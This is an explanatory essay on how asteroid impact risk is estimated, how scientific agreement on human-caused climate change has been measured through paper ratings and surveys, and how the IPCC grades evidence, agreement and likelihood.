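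Estimates of completeness, the share of objects already found, depend on the estimated total. By mid-2023 astronomers had found 10,502 objects that they thought were wider than 140 metres. That is 42% of the 25,000 estimated in the US preparedness strategy, but 53% of the 20,000 estimated in *NEOMOD 3*. Nugent and colleagues cite published completeness figures from 38% to just over 55%. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should narrow this range. According to *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025), the observatory's ten-year survey will find about 127,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes, three times as many as astronomers knew of in July 2026.

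### How often they hit Earth

Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that an average near-Earth object has about 2 chances in a billion of hitting Earth in a given year. With 20,000 objects wider than 140 metres, that means one impact every 19,000 to 24,000 years. For objects wider than 1 km, the interval is 570,000 to 660,000 years.

Nugent and colleagues calculated the impact rate more directly in 2025. They generated 5 million orbits with the *NEOMOD 2* software and used a Jet Propulsion Laboratory service to follow each one for 150 years. Three of the simulated objects hit Earth, which gives a rate of 3 / (5,000,000 × 150), or 4 in a billion per object per year. They multiplied this by an estimated 22,800 objects wider than 140 metres to get a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000, or one impact every 11,000 years.

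This is about twice the *NEOMOD 3* rate, but three hits are too few to show a real difference. At that rate, the students would have expected between one and two hits, and they would have got three or more by chance over a fifth of the time. The team gives a range of 6 to 12 in 100,000, based on one hit fewer or one more, but the random error in a count of three is larger than that. The estimate includes asteroids that astronomers have already found, none of which has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth soon. Leaving them out would lower the estimate by 38% to 55%.

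In 1958, when very few near-Earth asteroids were known, the astronomer Ernst Öpik estimated the same rate at about 5 in 100,000. Astronomers have since discovered thousands more, and most estimates are still within a few times that figure. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the undiscovered objects probably have orbits similar to those of the known ones.

Specialists agree less about small objects. Nesvorný and colleagues calculate that an object wider than 10 metres hits about every 40 years, but observations of fireballs in the atmosphere suggest one every 10 years. They call this discrepancy a problem and suspect they overestimated how reflective small asteroids are. The discrepancy has little effect on expected deaths because objects of that size rarely kill anyone.

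### How many people an impact would kill

Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the first comprehensive risk assessment for asteroids and comets in 1994, according to Boslough. They based their estimate of deaths from smaller impacts on the effects of nuclear explosions, and assumed that larger impacts would cause a worldwide disaster. They then combined the two estimates into one curve of deaths against size.

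Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, give the details of a very similar calculation. The area that a blast destroys grows with the energy raised to the power 2/3. They set the scale from the Tunguska explosion of 1908, in which an asteroid or comet blew up over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. With an average of 20 people per square kilometre of land, the number of deaths is

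N = 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

where Y is the energy in megatons. An explosion like Tunguska would kill about 14,000 people on average, although most would happen over places where nobody lives.

A large enough impact would also kill people far from the crater. Dust in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight, and if temperatures fell by a few degrees for many months, harvests would fail around the world. Few countries store enough food for a year. Morrison and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity. To decide how large such an impact must be, they used atmospheric calculations by Brian Toon and others, which suggested that a 100,000-megaton impact would cause regional crop losses and a 1-million-megaton impact would cause freezing temperatures worldwide. Toon's team called the range between these energies a "grey area", and Morrison and colleagues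 set their threshold within it, at 500,000 megatons. A stony asteroid with that energy would be slightly wider than the 1.5 km threshold that Chapman and Morrison used in 1994.

The estimated number of deaths jumps at the 500,000-megaton threshold, from about 13 million under the blast formula to an assumed 1.5 billion just above it, more than 100 times as many. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that the real change might be gradual and that they use a threshold because it is convenient.

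They then multiply the deaths by the frequency for each kind of impact:

| Kind of impact | Deaths per impact | Frequency | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to Tunguska | 14,000 on average | Every few centuries | Tens |
| Just above the catastrophe threshold | 1.5 billion | Twice in a million years | 3,000 |
| Similar to the one that ended the dinosaurs | 5 billion | Once in 100 million years | 50 |

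Tsunamis from large ocean impacts might add a few hundred deaths a year. Impacts just above the threshold for global effects account for most of the total. Smaller impacts are more frequent but kill people in only one region. Larger ones are much rarer, and their death toll can't exceed the world's population. Most of the estimated risk therefore comes from the part of the curve that is based on an assumption.

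### Why finding asteroids lowers the assessed risk

Alan Harris, the astronomer who worked with Chodas on the population counts, gave a simpler version of the calculation in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. In round numbers, an impact that kills a billion people happens once in a million years, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Surveys had found the asteroids that made up about 90% of that risk and shown that none of them would hit Earth in the next century or so. The undiscovered asteroids accounted for the remaining 100 or so expected deaths a year.

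Chapman and Morrison's figure is 3,000 because they assumed 1.5 times as many deaths per impact as Harris and twice as many impacts. Newer data support Harris's lower frequency. *NEOMOD 3* gives about 1.6 impacts per million years for all asteroids wider than 1 km, and impacts by asteroids above the threshold must be rarer. No comparable data exist for the number of deaths, so the choice between 1 billion and 1.5 billion is a matter of judgement.

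The fall from 1,000 to 100 reflects better knowledge, not a change in orbits, because analysts stop counting an asteroid once astronomers establish that it will miss Earth. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), an expert committee's report on planetary defense in the United States, compares this to looking both ways before crossing a street, which doesn't move any cars but shows whether crossing is safe. If a survey found a large asteroid on a collision course, the assessed risk would rise sharply, and governments could try to deflect the asteroid.

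Surveys have made the most progress with large asteroids, which are the easiest to see. At the end of 1992, astronomers had found less than 10% of those about 1 km wide. They had found about 55% of asteroids wider than 1 km by early 2004, nearly 85% by 2010 and about 95% by 2023.

As a survey nears completion, the estimate of the remaining risk becomes very sensitive to the estimated total number of asteroids. Suppose astronomers know of 800 asteroids wider than 1 km. If 830 exist, 30 are undiscovered. If 890 exist, which is within the error that Nesvorný and colleagues give, 90 are undiscovered and the remaining risk is three times as high. The same 7% difference in the total would matter little at the start of a survey.

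### How Harris arrived at 91 deaths a year

The National Research Council published Harris's more exact figure of 91 expected deaths per year. Harris assumed that surveys had found 85% of the asteroids wider than 1 km. In this estimate, an impact at the threshold of 1.5 km would kill 10% of the world's population, and the share would rise with size to 100% for asteroids wider than 10 km.

The result is close to the 100 in Harris's rough arithmetic, but partly by coincidence. The rough estimate attributes all the remaining deaths to large asteroids, whereas the detailed one attributes only about half to impacts above the threshold and the rest to smaller asteroids. Surveys had found only 85% of asteroids wider than 1 km, but they had removed more than 90% of the risk from large asteroids because they had found nearly all of the very largest.

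*The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) gave an earlier, higher estimate of about 150 deaths a year once surveys had found 90% of the asteroids wider than 1 km. The charity evaluator GiveWell cites the same number from a 2003 NASA report. Harris's lower figure reflects several revisions. Newer survey data suggested that impacts by objects 50 to 500 metres wide were two to three times rarer than the NASA team had assumed. Harris also lowered the estimated deaths from tsunamis and raised those from airbursts, in which an asteroid explodes before reaching the ground.

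The council warned that the tsunami revision might not be justified. The revision relied partly on 1960s research, based on nuclear tests, which suggested that very large waves break on the shallow continental shelf before they reach the coast. The council called this effect hypothetical. NASA modellers have since supported a low figure, and in 2019 they rated the average tsunami risk as low compared with other effects of an impact.

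The evidence on airbursts points towards a higher risk. An exploding asteroid carries its energy downwards as it falls, so it does more damage on the ground than a nuclear bomb of the same energy at the same height. Boslough and David Crawford calculated that 3 to 5 megatons could have caused the destruction at Tunguska, instead of the usual estimate of 10 to 20. Smaller asteroids are more numerous, so such explosions would happen every few hundred years and not every 2,000. Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015), in *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, later put the interval at about a thousand years. (Two astronomers named Alan W. Harris are among the authors, and the one who calculated the 91 deaths is not the first author.)

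### Where the catastrophe threshold lies

Toon's calculations suggested that asteroids 2 to 3 km wide could cause worldwide damage. NASA's 2003 study team set the threshold at 1.5 km to leave a safety margin, and Harris kept that figure. Boslough (2010) gives 3 km as the best estimate in *Minority Opinion*, a dissent published with the council's report after a dispute over comparing the 91 deaths with deaths from climate change. An asteroid 3 km wide has eight times the energy of one 1.5 km wide at the same speed.

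The estimate depends heavily on how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. According to Harris, about 30 asteroids wider than 1.5 km were still undiscovered in 2009. If each has 2 chances in a billion of hitting per year, the chance that one hits within 90 years is 30 × 90 × 2 in a billion, or about 5 in a million. This matches the 0.0005% Boslough gives for the rest of the century. But astronomers had already found every asteroid wider than 3 km, and none was on course to hit, so with a 3-km threshold the estimated chance of a global catastrophe from an asteroid this century is zero.

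Boslough concludes that 91 deaths a year is an upper bound, which is true only if the threshold can't be lower than 1.5 km. Morrison and colleagues thought it could be anywhere from 50,000 to 5 million megatons, the energy of asteroids from just under 1 km to just under 4 km wide. Before the surveys, this range meant that a person's lifetime chance of dying from an impact was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000. The threshold may also vary with the season and place of impact.

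### What newer models can and cannot answer

Newer models simulate many impacts individually. *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model* (Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson, 2017) introduced one called PAIR, which NASA uses. PAIR draws an asteroid's properties, including its density and speed, at random from plausible ranges and picks a place for it to hit. It then calculates the blast, heat and tsunami, and counts the people in the affected area. Analysts repeat this for millions of cases.

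The output is a range of outcomes with a probability for each, such as the yearly chance of an impact that affects at least a million people. This is more informative than an average. An average of 91 deaths a year, for example, doesn't show that 75% of impacts in the simulations for NASA's 2003 study killed nobody, because they happened over oceans or uninhabited land.

PAIR cannot determine how many people would die in a global catastrophe, so it uses a curve from NASA's study teams that relates an impact's energy to the share of humanity affected, with optimistic and pessimistic versions. Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*, describe the curve as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". They varied its shape to see how the estimated risk changed. Global effects dominated the long-term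 risk, which still depended mainly on the energy at which those effects begin, even after 25 years of better modelling.

Boslough reports that recent risk assessments broadly agree. This agreement is useful evidence about local damage but weak evidence about deaths in a global catastrophe, because some of the assessments do not estimate those deaths. The 2017 PAIR study covered only asteroids less than 300 metres wide. Reinhardt, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Asteroid Risk Assessment*, calculated the probability of an impact with global effects but not its consequences.

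### Baum's case that the human consequences are poorly known

In *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, Baum (2018) argues that even a perfect physical model would leave open the most important question, which is how an impact would affect people. Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed the literature on asteroid risk and found that researchers acknowledge the uncertainty about human consequences but mostly study physical and environmental effects. A physical model can estimate how much sunlight the dust would block, but not whether countries would share food or survivors would manage to rebuild.

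Baum also considers the possibility that a government mistakes an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliates. Morrison and colleagues and the National Research Council mention this danger, but their estimates of expected deaths do not include it. The evidence on its likelihood is mixed. An asteroid about 4 metres wide explodes in the atmosphere roughly once a year, and none has led to a war. When the Chelyabinsk asteroid exploded in 2013, US satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions recorded the flash, but did not automatically report it because it did not look like a weapon's. But Harris and colleagues point out that the explosion happened near a Russian nuclear weapons centre, and that under a cloudy sky its cause might not have been obvious. Many countries also lack such satellites.

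Because the consequences are so uncertain, Baum recommends caution. He proposes that policymakers use 100 metres as the diameter above which an asteroid might have global environmental effects, and 1 metre as the diameter above which one might trigger a nuclear war by mistake. The 100-metre figure is far below the usual threshold; an asteroid 1.5 km wide has more than 3,000 times the energy of one 100 metres wide. It also conflicts with NASA's modelling, which treats asteroids less than 300 metres wide as too small for global effects.

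At the *NEOMOD 3* rates, an object wider than 100 metres hits about every 14,000 years, so humans have probably lived through around 20 such impacts. This suggests that a typical impact of that size is unlikely to cause a worldwide disaster. It is weaker evidence about a society with nuclear weapons and global food markets, because no such society has experienced an impact that large. Baum's boundaries are best understood as safety margins rather than estimates of where catastrophe begins.

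### Long-period comets

Surveys have done little to reduce the risk from long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun. Most are too far away to see until they approach the inner solar system, so astronomers would have only months or a few years of warning. They can also hit at more than 50 km/s, compared with about 20 km/s for a typical asteroid, so a comet of the same mass can carry over six times the energy. The National Research Council judged that no proposed survey could come close to cataloguing all dangerous comets.

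NASA's 2003 study team estimated that these comets made up about 1% or less of the total impact risk before the surveys began. If that total was 1,000 deaths a year, comets accounted for at most about 10. That was a negligible share at the time, but 10 deaths a year is about a tenth of the 91 that remained in 2010. The council expected that comets might make up most of the remaining risk once surveys had found 90% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres.

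The 1% estimate is uncertain. The council and Chapman both took it from the 2003 study, so their agreement does not confirm it. Ten years earlier, Morrison and colleagues had said only that comets probably hit less than 25% as often as asteroids of the same energy. If the true figure were close to that limit, comets would account for about 250 expected deaths per year, almost three times Harris's figure for all undiscovered asteroids.

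## How agreement that humans are warming the climate has been counted

Since 2004, researchers have measured agreement about the cause of global warming mainly by rating published papers or surveying scientists. Most results for climate specialists are around 90% or higher, and the best known is 97%. Each figure depends on whose views the researchers counted, which claim they tested and how they treated papers or people that took no position.

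Together, the counts show overwhelming agreement, which here means that nearly everyone in a defined group accepts a stated claim and that researchers have counted the few who don't. The three asteroid centres could be unanimous about 2024 YR4, but there are thousands of climate scientists, and people disagree about who belongs in the group.

### Rating papers

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes analysed the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003, which she had found by searching a database for "global climate change". Her article gave the search phrase as "climate change", which would have matched far more papers, and Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) fixed the error. She compared the abstracts with a conclusion of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC had judged that greenhouse gases probably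 caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

Oreskes found that none of the 928 papers disputed that humans are warming the climate. She counted 75% as accepting it, but that share included papers about the effects of climate change or ways to limit it, whose authors she assumed accepted the human cause. The other 25%, which she counted as taking no position, dealt with research methods or ancient climates.

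Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, extended the method to 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Their raters were 24 volunteers from a website that rebuts climate scepticism, and 12 of them did 97% of the work. Two people rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it or where it appeared. They used a seven-level scale:

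| Level | What the abstract states or implies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Humans are the main cause of recent warming |
| 2 | Humans are causing warming, with no share given |
| 3 | Human causation, by implication only |
| 4 | No position, or the cause is uncertain |
| 5 | Humans have had little effect, by implication only |
| 6 | An explicit rejection, with no share given |
| 7 | Humans have caused less than half of the warming |

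The two raters initially disagreed about the level for 33% of abstracts. After comparing their reasons, they still disagreed about 16%, and a third person decided those.

The team also applied this scale to nearly the same set of papers that Oreskes had used. They rated only 28% as endorsing human causation, compared with 75% in the earlier study, because they did not assume that a paper about the effects of climate change accepts that humans are causing it. The share of endorsements therefore depends heavily on how readily a rater infers an opinion. Neither study found any rejections, despite this difference in method.

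Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the 2013 count for papers added to the database between 2012 and November 2020. They searched for "climate change" without requiring the word "global" and got 88,125 results. They drew 3,000 of these at random, set aside 282 that were not about climate science and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. Mark Lynas alone rated the papers, and the team did not ask the papers' authors to check the ratings, so this count has fewer safeguards against a rater's bias than the 2013 one.

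Lynas and colleagues also searched directly for sceptical papers. They used a program to identify words that were common in the sceptical papers from the 2013 study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and to score all 88,125 papers by those words. Among the 1,000 highest scorers, they found 28 sceptical papers. The random sample of 3,000 had contained four, one of which was also among the 28, so the two methods together found 31. But four in 3,000 suggests about 120 in the full set, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 300, so the word search probably missed many.

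### What to do with silent papers

About two thirds of the abstracts in the 2013 study, 7,930 in all, took no position on the cause of warming. The raters found 3,896 that endorsed the view that humans are causing it and 78 that rejected it. They also reread 1,000 of the abstracts that had seemed neutral, found five that called the cause uncertain, and scaled this up to an estimated 40. The famous 97% is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 abstracts that took a position or called the cause uncertain.

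The figures from both studies change depending on how papers that take no position on human-caused warming are counted. The 2021 figures exclude papers that were not about climate science.

| Treatment of silent papers | Cook and colleagues | Lynas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3,896 of 4,014, or 97.1% | 845 of 849, or 99.5% |
| Count them as not endorsing | 3,896 of 11,944, or 32.6% | 845 of 2,718, or 31.1% |
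| Count them as agreeing | 11,826 of 11,944, or 99.0% | 2,714 of 2,718, or 99.85% |

The two studies' headline figures come from different rows of the table. The 2013 team excluded papers that stated no position and got 97%, whereas Lynas and colleagues counted them as agreeing and got more than 99%. Under that rule, the 2013 data already gave 99%, so part of the apparent growth in agreement comes from a change of definition. Rejections became rarer under either rule, but the wider search phrase brought in different kinds of papers, so the two studies can't establish a precise trend.

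If abstracts that take no position are counted as not endorsing human-caused warming, only about a third endorse it. Sceptics sometimes cite that figure, but it is a poor measure of opinion. Few geologists endorse plate tectonics in their abstracts, so the same rule would imply that they have no consensus on it. Papers that never mention an issue also don't contribute to a debate about it, and Cook's stated aim, according to HeraldNet's *There's no scientific debate about climate change*, was to find out whether scientists were still debating the issue in the literature.

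Counting silence as agreement has the opposite weakness, because some papers, such as one on measuring the thickness of polar ice, reveal little about what their authors think. Lynas and colleagues argue that scientists who doubted human causation would hardly keep publishing studies on the effects of climate change without raising the question, which is plausible for papers of that kind.

The best evidence about papers whose abstracts take no position is how their own authors rated them. Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors, asking them to rate their papers based on the full text, and received ratings for 2,142 papers. Where the abstract took no position, the authors rated 54% of the papers as endorsing human causation. They rated only 39 of all 2,142 papers as rejecting it. Even if all 39 had neutral abstracts, they would make up less than 3% of the papers with neutral abstracts. These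 ratings come from only the 14% of contacted authors who replied.

The 97% also combines claims of different strengths. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, counted 65 abstracts out of 11,944 that attributed most of the warming to humans in explicit, quantified terms, and 10 that put the human share below half. Agreement among those 75 papers was 87%. About three quarters of the endorsements were implied rather than stated.

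The scale can also rate the same view in opposite ways, depending on how it is stated. Raters would count a paper that put the human share of warming at 40% as a rejection, but would count it as an endorsement if it said only that humans are warming the planet. The 97% is good evidence that scientists rarely dispute human causation in print, but weaker evidence that they agree humans caused more than half of the warming. Asking scientists directly is a better test of that.

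### Surveying scientists

In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to answer a questionnaire that took less than two minutes, and 3,146 did. Of those who responded, 82% said human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. The 97% often quoted from this survey comes from a much smaller group of 79 scientists who named climate science as their field and had devoted more than half of their recent papers to climate change. Of these, 77 answered the question and 75 said yes. If the 77 were a random sample of such specialists, the true share could be from about 91% to almost 100%.

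Agreement was much lower in some other fields, at 47% among economic geologists and 64% among meteorologists, though the figure for meteorologists comes from only 36 people. Counting only climate specialists is reasonable, since a specialist in ore deposits has no special knowledge of the atmosphere, but it is inaccurate to describe 75 climate specialists as "97% of scientists".

"Significant" is also a weak word, because someone who attributed 30% of the warming to humans could answer yes. Ten years later, Myers, Doran and colleagues asked about a stronger claim in *Consensus revisited* (2021). They contacted 10,929 Earth scientists and received 2,780 answers. Of the 153 respondents whose climate expertise the team had confirmed independently, all but two (98.7%) said the planet was warming mostly because of human activity. All those who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015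 and 2019 agreed.

Two other surveys help show how much the wording and choice of group matter. Neil Stenhouse and others surveyed members of the American Meteorological Society. Bart Verheggen and others surveyed climate researchers and deliberately included people who had signed statements critical of mainstream climate science.

| Survey and group | Claim | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman, 77 climate specialists | Human activity is a significant factor | 97% |
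| Stenhouse, 124 climate specialists | Humans have contributed to the warming | 93% |
| The same 124 people | The warming is mostly human-caused | 78% |
| Verheggen, 623 people with more than 10 climate papers | Human greenhouse gases caused over half of the warming | 89% |
| Myers and colleagues, 153 confirmed experts | The warming is mostly human-caused | 98.7% |

In Stenhouse's survey, agreement among the same people differed by 15 percentage points depending on the claim. Most of those who did not agree with the less widely accepted claim still did not deny a human role, as 10% thought human and natural causes were equally important and 6% thought scientists did not know enough to tell.

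Survey results also depend on how people who give no definite answer are counted. Of the 1,868 people who responded to Verheggen's survey, 1,461 gave a definite answer on the claim about greenhouse gases, and 84% of those accepted it. If the rest were counted as not agreeing, the figure would be 66%.

Nonresponse can also bias a survey, since people with strong views may be more likely to answer. About a quarter of the scientists contacted in 2019 replied. If experts who doubted human causation had been only a fifth as likely to reply as their colleagues, the two dissenters would represent ten, and agreement among the experts would still be 94%. True agreement could therefore be lower than the survey found, but the bias would have to be extreme for experts to be evenly split.

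In 2010, William Anderegg and others used signed public statements on climate change, rather than a questionnaire, to sort 1,372 researchers by whether they were convinced that humans are warming the climate. About 66% were in the convinced group, but the share was 97% to 98% among the 200 who had published the most on climate. *Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change, says Stanford-led analysis* (2010) reports that the unconvinced were also far less prominent, judged by how often other scientists cited their work.

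Only three of the 1,372 scientists fell into both groups, two of them by mistake, according to a defence of the method on the website RealClimate. However, scientists who sign public statements may differ from those who never do. A signature is also less precise than an answer to a question, because a single statement can combine claims about science with claims about policy.

### Which of Tol's objections change the result

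The economist Richard Tol has made the most detailed criticism of the 2013 paper count. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, Tol (2014) argues that the study failed to demonstrate the consensus, though he writes that he has "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct". Skeptical Science, the website whose volunteers did the rating, quotes him elsewhere as placing the consensus "in the high nineties".

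Tol objects first to the sample. Searching for "climate change" without "global" returned about four times as many papers, and the narrower search over-represented some fields and missed many papers by the most prolific researchers. He could not tell whether this raised or lowered the result. The 2021 study largely settles this question, because it used the broader phrase and still found very few rejections. It reports, however, that the narrower search would have missed most of its sceptical papers, so the 2013 team probably missed some too.

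Tol also argues that the ratings contained many errors. When the raters reconsidered an abstract, they moved it towards rejection more often than towards endorsement. Tol estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong and assumed that correcting them would shift the ratings in the same way. This lowered agreement from 98% (excluding the 40 uncertain abstracts) to 91%. If 91% is correct, the raters missed roughly 280 rejections and found only 78.

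Scientists' ratings of their own papers suggest a much smaller error. For the 2,142 papers rated this way, the volunteers had found 12 rejections and the authors reported 39, so the volunteers did miss some dissent. But the authors also reported many more endorsements, so agreement among papers that took a position was only slightly lower by their ratings (97.2%) than by the volunteers' (98.5%). Tol points out that 63% of the paired ratings differed, but most differed by only one level, and just 0.7% were an endorsement in one case and a rejection in the other.

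Tol's objection about relevance is stronger. Most of the papers that took a position were about the effects of climate change or ways to limit it, not its cause. An expert on carbon taxes who mentions human-caused warming is relying on other people's research. Tol therefore calls the 97% "a vote of confidence by the broader climate research literature" in the specialists who study causes. Agreement was about 99% in papers on effects and policy but 93% to 94% in papers on methods and past climates. Tol lowers the second figure to about 90% by assuming that raters misread these papers as often as he thinks they misread the others.

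The 97% figure measures acceptance among climate researchers in general, and agreement was a few points lower in the more relevant papers. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people directly, although many climate specialists also study effects rather than causes. Agreement that humans are the main cause ranges from 78% to 98.7% across surveys, a wider spread than the often-repeated 97% suggests.

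Tol is also right that the slight rise in agreement Cook and colleagues reported came from a change in the mix of papers. Papers on effects and policy, where agreement was always higher, had become a larger share of the total. When he split the papers by subject, he found no significant rise within either group.

Tol asked in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) how the team had kept its raters independent and why it had not tested for systematic differences between them. He wrote that clear answers would establish the study as the best estimate of the consensus. He also listed results from other surveys, which ranged from 7% to 100%.

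Cook replied in 2016 with Oreskes, Doran, Anderegg, Verheggen and other researchers who had measured the consensus. They pointed out that the 7% came from a subgroup selected for being unconvinced, so it did not measure agreement among researchers overall. Among people who publish climate research, they put agreement at 90% to 100%, depending on the question, the date and the sample, and found that it generally rose with expertise. They were defending their own studies, so the reply is not an outside review, but those studies used different methods and mostly different groups of people.

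Counting the experts who agree cannot establish why they agree. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, grants that people alarmed about climate change may be more likely to enter the field, that groups can reinforce their own views and that editors can favour some conclusions. Any of these would raise the count without making it more likely that humans are warming the climate. The center considers that claim well supported because several independent lines of evidence point to humans as the cause and no other explanation accounts for them all.

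### What the dissenters of 2025 disputed

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five prominent critics of mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that natural variability and the Sun may have contributed more to recent warming than most scientists think. They also argued that climate models exaggerate future warming and that the economic damage will be smaller than people commonly believe.

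Someone could hold most of these views and still answer yes to Doran and Zimmerman's question. Christy, Curry and Spencer were well-known critics when the 2013 count appeared, yet according to the Niskanen Center, none of them had written any of the ten papers that put the human share of warming below half. They mostly dispute how strong the warming will be and how much harm it will do.

More than 85 scientists replied with a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the five of misrepresenting the research. Other critics objected to the lack of proper review, and comments excerpted in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #36 2025* (2025) called for transparent peer review and "very substantial revision" before any federal agency relied on the report. Comparing the sizes of the two groups (85 of 90, or 94%) does not measure consensus, since their members took part because of their views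 or their willingness to defend them.

In September 2025 the National Academies published a review concluding that the evidence of harm to human health and welfare from greenhouse gases is beyond scientific dispute. This goes further than the claim that humans are warming the planet. An expert committee reached the conclusion by weighing evidence, not by counting how many scientists agree, and the conclusion does not settle how large the harm will be.

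The review was relevant to a 2009 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The agency revoked the finding in February 2026, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. That is a legal question, which agreement among scientists about the cause of warming could not settle.

### What the percentages leave out

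These counts cover the first of the four kinds of claim that experts can make about a hazard, in this case that humans are warming the planet. Some also cover part of the second, that humans have caused most of the warming so far. None of the percentages covers climate sensitivity, the number of people who will die or the chance of a global catastrophe. The Niskanen Center similarly warns that activists often extend the 97% to statements about future effects and the need for action.

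*99.9% Of Scientists Agree Climate Emergency Caused By Humans* (Watts 2021), the Guardian's report on the 2021 paper count, overstated the finding in its headline. It turned a share of papers into a share of scientists, and human-caused warming into a "climate emergency". Lynas and colleagues also overreach when they conclude that their study helps confirm there is "no remaining scientific uncertainty about the urgency and gravity" of cutting emissions, but they had rated the abstracts only for what was stated or implied about the cause of warming.

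The rating scale occasionally mixes cause with severity. One of its examples of an explicit rejection is an abstract that found "little support for the catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect". A scientist who accepts that humans cause the warming but doubts that it will be disastrous could write that. Raters who followed the example may have counted some disagreement about severity as disagreement about cause, which would slightly understate agreement on the cause.

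Some researchers treat the two claims separately. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, psychologists asked members of the public about the statements that 97% of climate scientists agree human-caused climate change is happening and that 88% agree it constitutes a crisis. The second is closer to a judgement of severity, but "crisis" specifies no temperature, death toll or probability. Two scientists could both call climate change a crisis even if one expected costly but manageable damage and the other feared the collapse of civilization.

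## How the IPCC grades evidence, agreement and likelihood

IPCC authors read the research on a question, write down what they think it supports, and grade each main finding, rather than counting how many scientists agree. One report can therefore treat human-caused warming as a fact while giving a low grade to an estimate of how fast Antarctica will lose ice. About 12 to 15 scientists write each chapter, according to *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, so a grade is the judgement of a small team working under shared rules.

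### From the literature to a graded finding

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for grading evidence and agreement, and the sixth assessment used the same scales. A team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rates agreement as low, medium or high. If many studies use different methods and reach the same result, the evidence is robust and agreement is high. If only two studies exist and they match, agreement may be high although the evidence is limited.

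Under IPCC procedures (2013), "agreement" means agreement in the published literature. No percentage of papers or scientists separates medium agreement from high, so the rating can't be compared directly with the 97% from the paper counts.

The team combines the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. The note allows some flexibility, so two teams could assign different levels of confidence to the same combination of evidence and agreement. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings and assigns no confidence level. Teams are supposed to include low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern and explain why they included them.

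Likelihood is a separate scale, for outcomes whose probability the team can estimate:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

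The categories overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. "About as likely as not" means that the probability is near one half, and under the note, authors may not use it to mean that they don't know.

Which scale a team may use depends on how much it knows about the quantity:

| What the team can establish | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Not even whether the quantity will rise or fall | Evidence and agreement only |
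| The direction of change, or its rough size | Confidence, where possible |
| A range of values | Likelihood where possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or range | Likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles |

For the last two rows, the team must have high or very high confidence in the analysis behind the numbers. It may then leave out the confidence level, so "very likely" on its own should mean that the team trusts the estimate. If the evidence is overwhelming, the team can drop both scales and state a fact. The IPCC's sixth assessment repeats this option and uses it for the claim that humans have warmed the planet, which it calls unequivocal.

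Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view, become too sure of it, and stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest, but don't require, that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. A published grade doesn't show whether the team did this.

### What reviewers and governments can change

Outside experts usually have eight weeks to comment on the first draft of each chapter. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft. Review editors who did not write the chapter check that the authors address the comments, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, the work involves 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 comments.

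Governments' influence is greatest in the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of each report. Their delegates approve it line by line and by consensus, with the scientists present. They only "accept" the chapters, which under the IPCC's (2024) definition means endorsing them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. Delegates can reword a sentence of the summary, add detail or remove it, but they can't insert a finding that contradicts the chapters.

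After governments approve the summary, the authors may edit the chapters to make them consistent with it. Such edits can have little effect on the science. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC replaced an example about climate sensitivity in the first chapter with the approved wording from the summary. Every number that appeared in both versions was the same. The new wording added confidence levels and left out a statement that sensitivity was virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C.

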